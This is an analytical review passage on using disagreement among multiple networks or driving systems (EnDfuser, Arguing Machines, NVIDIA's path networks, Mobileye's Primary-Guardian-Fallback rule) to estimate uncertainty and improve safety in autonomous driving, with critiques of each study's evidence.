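*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes EnDfuser, a more recent planner that responds to variation between plans. The planner uses a diffusion model, a network that starts with random positions and removes the randomness step by step until they form a plan. Starting from 128 different sets of random positions gives 128 plans for the same scene. A graphics processor can generate them all at once, so EnDfuser plans about 29 times a second, nearly as often as when it generates only one plan each time.

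Despite the name "ensemble diffusion", all 128 plans come from one set of trained weights, like the samples in Monte Carlo dropout, rather than from separate ensemble members. If the network has learned to ignore a certain kind of trailer, all 128 plans may run into one. The variation between plans mainly reflects the range of behaviour the network learned from its training data.

The researchers added a safety rule that makes the car brake when the variance of the planned speeds exceeds 0.4, a standard deviation of about 0.6 m/s. They tested it in CARLA on two sets of routes, LAV and Longest6. LAV uses towns that were not in the training data, while Longest6 uses familiar towns with heavier traffic. The driving score multiplies the share of each route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction.

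| Routes | Safety rule | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | off | 76.4 | 98.7% | 0.37 |
| LAV | on | 78.1 | 98.9% | 0.32 |
| Longest6 | off | 62.6 | 91.8% | 1.10 |
| Longest6 | on | 61.9 | 90.1% | 1.02 |

The paper's abstract reports the LAV result as a 1.7% improvement, but the difference is 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The scores came from 27 evaluations with a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points, so the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors even if the evaluations were independent. On Longest6, the rule lowered the score because the car completed less of its routes. Collisions with vehicles fell slightly on both sets of routes, and more trips ran out of time.

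A car that brakes more often also drives more slowly, which alone could reduce collisions. The researchers checked this by turning off the rule and lowering EnDfuser's speed by a fixed amount on every LAV route. A reduction of 1 km/h raised the driving score about as much as the rule did, but caused more timeouts. This is some evidence that the rule made the car brake at useful moments, although the differences are again small. The other studies in this section would be more convincing with a similar check.

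It is also unclear how often the rule took effect. According to the paper, the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of roughly 700,000 frames during a full run of Longest6, which is at most seven frames. Braking in so few frames could hardly explain the lower average speed the researchers observed with the rule on, so either the percentage is wrong or much of the measured effect is noise.

The researchers also examined the 100 moments with the highest variance in one full run. Of these, 83 involved other road users, which suggests that variance could help developers find difficult scenes in a large set of recordings. Only seven involved a collision, and nine more involved other unsafe driving. At the average rate in the table, a full run of Longest6 would include about 55 collisions with vehicles, so most crashes probably occurred without unusually high variance.

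Separately trained networks might have detected more of the crashes. The researchers had already trained three copies of EnDfuser from different random seeds, but they evaluated each copy on its own. Running the three together on the same routes would show whether their disagreement warns of crashes that the variation within one network misses.

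## Evidence from physical vehicles and production systems

In a simulator, researchers can check each network's output against the true position of every object. On a real road, those positions aren't known while the car is moving. The largest study of disagreement in real traffic therefore treated each moment when control passed back to the human driver as a sign of difficulty.

### A second network compared with Autopilot

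Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, trained a network to steer and compared its output with that of Tesla's Autopilot, whose software they could not inspect. They had 420 hours of recordings from 16 Teslas in which the first version of Autopilot controlled both speed and steering. Their network took as input the changes between video frames over the previous second and output a steering angle.

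To measure disagreement, the researchers capped both steering angles at 10 degrees either side of straight ahead, divided them by 10, and added up the differences between them over 30 frames, or one second. They counted a total above 10 as disagreement, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees.

The recordings contained 6,500 disengagements, in which either the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control. The researchers sampled one-second windows evenly from ordinary driving and from disengagement periods, which ran from five seconds before each disengagement to one second after. With the threshold at 10, the average error rate was 9.6%, which they report as 90.4% accuracy. The abstract describes 90.4% as the share of difficult disengagements the method predicted, but the experiment measured accuracy across both kinds of window.

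Ordinary driving is far more common on the road than in that balanced sample. Disengagement periods made up about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the error rate was 9.6% for both disengagement and ordinary windows, only about one in five flagged seconds would have belonged to a disengagement.

Some features of the test may have inflated the result. In the second after a disengagement, the driver may already be steering, in which case the test compares the second network's output with the driver's steering rather than Autopilot's. Drivers also take over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the motorway, and the output of a network trained on lane-keeping will differ from the steering of a car heading for an exit.

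The second network was also not fully independent of Autopilot, because it learned from steering recorded while Autopilot was in control. Despite its different design, it may have learned to repeat Autopilot's regular mistakes, in which case the two systems would have agreed when they made them.

Fridman and colleagues also installed the network in a Tesla Model S, with its own camera and a screen that warned the driver of disagreements. The screen lagged the camera by less than 200 milliseconds. As a demonstration, they drove the car in the evening rush hour. They report that the system appeared to work reliably, but they did not count its detections or false alarms, so the study's measurements come from recordings.

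### How much a human added to two image classifiers

The same paper includes an experiment on ImageNet photographs that involved no driving. The researchers compared two classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and assumed that a person would correctly label every image on which the classifiers' first choices differed. Those choices differed on 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the total. In the table, top-1 error is the share of images for which the first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the first five choices.

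| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| The two networks combined, no human | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Human labels a random 23.3% of images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Human labels the images in dispute | 10.7% | 2.8% |

The paper's best-known result is a reduction in top-5 error from 8.0% to 2.8%, but combining the networks without a person reduced error by only 0.2 percentage points. Having a person who made no mistakes label as many randomly chosen images as the networks disagreed on reduced it by 1.8 points. Having that person label the disputed images instead reduced it by a further 3.4 points, so disagreement was a good guide to which images needed attention.

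Because the person corrected every disputed image, the remaining top-1 error of 10.7% comes from images for which both networks chose the same wrong class. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.3% of the images, and they would often have chosen different wrong classes. Fridman and colleagues emphasise how differently the two networks behaved, but these figures show that the networks also shared many errors.

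A car could not hand nearly a quarter of its decisions to a person, and a driver with two seconds to respond would sometimes be wrong.

### Three networks on a small car

*Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, a 2019 conference paper by Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes an experiment in which several networks steered a physical one-fifth-scale car around an oval track. All the computation ran on board. One network used satellite positioning (GPS) and the car's motion, a second used the left camera, and a third used the right camera. Each could drive the car alone. The networks had learned from 100 laps driven by a conventional control program with a target speed of 5 m/s.

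Twenty times a second, the software ran each network ten times with Monte Carlo dropout and steered using the output of the network with the lowest total variance. Lee and colleagues rejected a weighted average because blending a left turn with a right turn could be dangerous.

They then disrupted the sensors with false GPS readings that placed the car outside the track and grey bars that covered parts of the camera images. When any one network drove alone, the car crashed soon after the disruption began in all ten of that network's trials. With all three networks available, the car completed three runs of 17 laps without a crash. The table gives the share of time each network was steering.

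| Disrupted sensor | GPS network | Left-camera network | Right-camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The 51 laps are a closed-loop measurement on a physical vehicle, but they provide limited evidence. Only 18 included disruption, and in 12 of those it affected the cameras, which the software seldom relied on. Even if the 18 laps were independent, the true crash rate under disruption could plausibly be as high as 15% per lap. The disruption was also intermittent, so each affected network still received normal input at times.

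The selection rule works only if the networks' variances are comparable. False GPS readings raised the GPS network's variance by orders of magnitude, but the grey bars only doubled the left-camera network's variance. A network that stayed overconfident when its sensor failed would keep control of the car. Lee and colleagues did not disrupt all three sensors at once, and they left the safety of the switch itself for later work.

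### Comparing complete driving systems

Full-sized cars can also carry several complete driving systems, called channels, each with its own software and sometimes its own sensors. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) examined whether one channel could compensate for another's mistakes in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. They studied the mistakes using evidence from real roads, but their evidence about combining channels comes from simulation.

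Researchers classified more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. They separated faults, such as a computer error, from functional insufficiencies, in which the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as when it fails to predict that a pedestrian will cross. Insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults. A second copy of the same system can take over after a computer fails, but it would probably make the same wrong prediction about the pedestrian.

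The researchers also watched 32 public videos, just over ten hours in total, of test drives in cars from nine brands. By comparing the road with the car's display, they found 71 scenes in which the system made an error. They judged that 62 of these could have become dangerous if the driver had not intervened or if other road users had behaved differently. Some videos came from the companies, which may have chosen favourable drives.

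Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems (Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot) in a simulator to compare channels in identical traffic. A script drove the car, so this was an open-loop test. Across 11 scenarios, Apollo and Autoware.Auto each made nine errors and openpilot made 24. Apollo was the most capable overall, but in one scenario it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto, which was designed for parking, detected the cyclist as soon as they reached the crossroads.

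The cyclist case shows that a weaker channel can sometimes be right when the best one is wrong. To benefit from this, the car must identify the right channel in time. Fu and colleagues propose checking every channel's planned path against every channel's model of the surroundings, which gives nine combinations for three channels. In their example, two of the three channels detect a child crossing the street, but only one plans to stop. A majority vote on the plans would keep the car moving, while the cross-check would reveal that two of the paths lead towards the child.

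A later test of this approach produced many false alarms. Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas (2025), in *Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification*, ran two driving systems in CARLA and compared the objects they detected, their estimated positions and their safety scores. The method identified 87% of the scenarios that the person running the simulation considered hazardous, but that person judged 48% of the hazards it identified to be unrealistic. One of the two systems was too cautious about its surroundings, and the other failed to detect pedestrians. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest using the comparison to find such weaknesses across a fleet of cars, where a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time but does not make a car brake.

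### NVIDIA's three path networks

The chip company NVIDIA has described a system, designed around 2019, that used agreement between three networks as a live measure of confidence. The networks found the path ahead in different ways. LaneNet detected lane lines, PathNet detected the edges of the drivable path whether or not the road had lane lines, and PilotNet predicted the centre of the path from examples of human driving. A detailed map could serve as a fourth input.

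The outputs need a common form before software can compare them. For example, if LaneNet places the lane lines 1.8 metres to the left of the car and 1.6 metres to the right, the centre of the lane is 0.1 metres to the left. A PilotNet path in the same place agrees with LaneNet, but if PathNet includes an exit lane and places the centre a metre to the right, the disagreement is large enough to matter. NVIDIA's display coloured the predicted centre line green when the inputs agreed strongly and red when they disagreed, to help judge when the car could continue driving itself and when the human should take over.

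NVIDIA aimed to use the system to drive a 50-mile motorway loop in Silicon Valley without a disengagement. It described the networks' outputs as "largely independent" because the networks had different architectures, training data and outputs. In its account, NVIDIA doesn't report how often the networks made errors together or how often they were correct when they agreed. The claim of independence is reasonable for worn lane markings, which should affect LaneNet most, but less convincing for spray or low sun if the networks share a camera.

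### A conventional planner beside a learned one

By 2026 NVIDIA had moved from combining path networks to running two complete driving systems side by side. Its announcement of software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes an end-to-end network that does most of the driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that provides redundancy and limits on behaviour. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes the same pairing for a planned robotaxi. Both sources are the company's own descriptions of its designs and include no test results.

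Accounts differ on how the car chooses between the two systems. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive said that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a second-hand report on a demonstration in San Francisco, describes the car as picking the safer and more comfortable of two paths, usually the one from the learned system.

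The difference affects safety because a confident mistake will not trigger a switch that depends only on the learned planner's own confidence. An evaluator that checks both paths against the conventional system's model of the road can catch that mistake, provided the conventional system has detected the obstacle. Neither account covers how the evaluator measures confidence or safety, or how often the conventional system takes control.

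It is also not entirely clear which learned model runs in the car. NVIDIA states on its product page that its Alpamayo model is deployed in the end-to-end system, but in its technical description it calls the Alpamayo models teachers that run in data centres, from which developers can distil smaller networks for cars. Both statements could be true if the car runs a distilled version, and Soares describes distillation as part of preparing the production software.

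### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

In Mobileye's design, as Fu and colleagues describe it, one subsystem uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. The two cannot always check each other. For example, the radar-lidar subsystem cannot correct a camera that mistakes a red traffic light for green, because radar can't detect the light's colour.

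Two subsystems also cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. A third would break the tie on a yes-or-no question, but three planners may produce three different paths. Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule deals with this by giving the subsystems different roles. The primary plans a path, and the guardian checks whether it is acceptable. If it is, the car follows it; otherwise, the car follows the fallback's path.

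For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, this rule gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote. If the primary and the guardian agree, they form a majority, and the car follows them. If they disagree, the fallback must agree with one of them, so following it means following the majority.

The rule also works when no two paths match. Suppose a branch blocks the middle of the road. The primary plans to pass on the left and the fallback on the right, while the guardian would have stopped if it had been planning. A vote among these plans would produce no majority. Under Mobileye's rule, the guardian only has to check whether the left-hand path is safe. The table covers all possible cases.

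| Primary's path | Guardian | Fallback's path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accepts it | Safe or unsafe | Safe |
| Safe | Wrongly rejects it | Safe | Safe |
| Safe | Wrongly rejects it | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Rejects it | Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe | Rejects it | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Wrongly accepts it | Safe or unsafe | Unsafe |

Every unsafe result requires at least two of the three subsystems to fail. If the subsystems fail independently, each with probability p, the probabilities in the three unsafe rows add up to 3p² − 2p³, exactly as for a majority vote. The 3cp² bound from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also applies.

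This reasoning assumes that the guardian tests whether a path is safe, not whether it resembles the guardian's own plan. A guardian that rejected every unfamiliar path would reject the left-hand one here, and the car would depend on the fallback alone. The fallback's path must also start from the car's position at the switch, because a path that was safe from the middle of the lane may not be safe once the car has begun to steer left.

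The benefit still depends on how rarely two subsystems fail together, which Mobileye did not measure in its 2017 argument. Fu and colleagues argue that all channels, however different, will inevitably share some insufficiencies, and that the car must then brake or hand over to a person. This objection applies to this design too. In their simulations, Apollo missed two objects, Autoware.Auto four and openpilot 17, but these separate counts do not show how many objects all three missed.

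Knight and Leveson's programs and the two ImageNet classifiers failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neither comparison involved different sensors. Mobileye's subsystems do use different sensors, so their failures may well be closer to independent. Published counts of the subsystems' joint and separate failures would show whether they are.

### What safety standards ask of redundant channels

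ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. A developer can divide an ASIL D requirement between two channels that each meet a lower level, but only with evidence that the channels are sufficiently independent. The developer must check for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and for faults that could spread from one channel to the other. Two copies of one program are not automatically independent enough, because they contain the same design errors.

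*Dual Image Cropping Algorithm* describes a system aimed at ASIL D. Two lane-detection channels exchange their outputs, and voters compare them to detect a random hardware fault in either channel. The average difference between the channels' distances to the lane markings was 3 centimetres. This agreement does not show that either distance was correct, since both channels could follow the same old lane marking through roadworks.

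Such mistakes fall under a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functional insufficiencies. According to Fu and colleagues, its possible system-level remedies include redundancy, diversity, monitoring and restrictions on where the system may operate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards and covers the specification, training, testing and monitoring of AI in road vehicles. A developer relying on several networks therefore needs two separate arguments, one about hardware and software faults and another about scenes that all the networks may misread.

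Some redundant systems address only component failure. Electronic Design's *Startup Taps NXP Processors to Enable Safer Self-Driving Trucks* (2025) describes a computer in Kodiak's self-driving trucks that works independently of the main driving system and can bring the truck to a controlled stop if a key component of that system or the truck fails. The article does not describe this computer as a second network that checks the main system's decisions. It might therefore never activate if the planner is working but fails to detect a stationary trailer.

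### Safety ratings and crash records

The CLA with NVIDIA's parallel systems earned a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, and NVIDIA presents this as support for its approach. The rating is independent, but it covers the whole car, including how well the body protects occupants in a crash. It does not compare the car with one that has only the learned planner. Drivers must also supervise the system at all times, so the car's crash record on the road will partly reflect how attentive they are.

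California's disengagement reports don't isolate the effect of combining networks either. Fu and colleagues found that neither the reports nor the test-drive videos show what the individual channels inside a car were doing, and that companies describe the causes of disengagements in varying detail. None of these company statements, ratings or road records shows how combining networks alone affects crashes.

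An operator could measure that effect by running two fleets that differ only in whether the second system can intervene. If cars with a single system crash once every 10,000 hours and the second system halves that rate, each fleet would need to drive about 470,000 hours for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. Another method, which would require less driving, is to record each time the second system takes over and then simulate what the first system would have done. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated road users behaved, but the operator would learn from every intervention without waiting for crashes.
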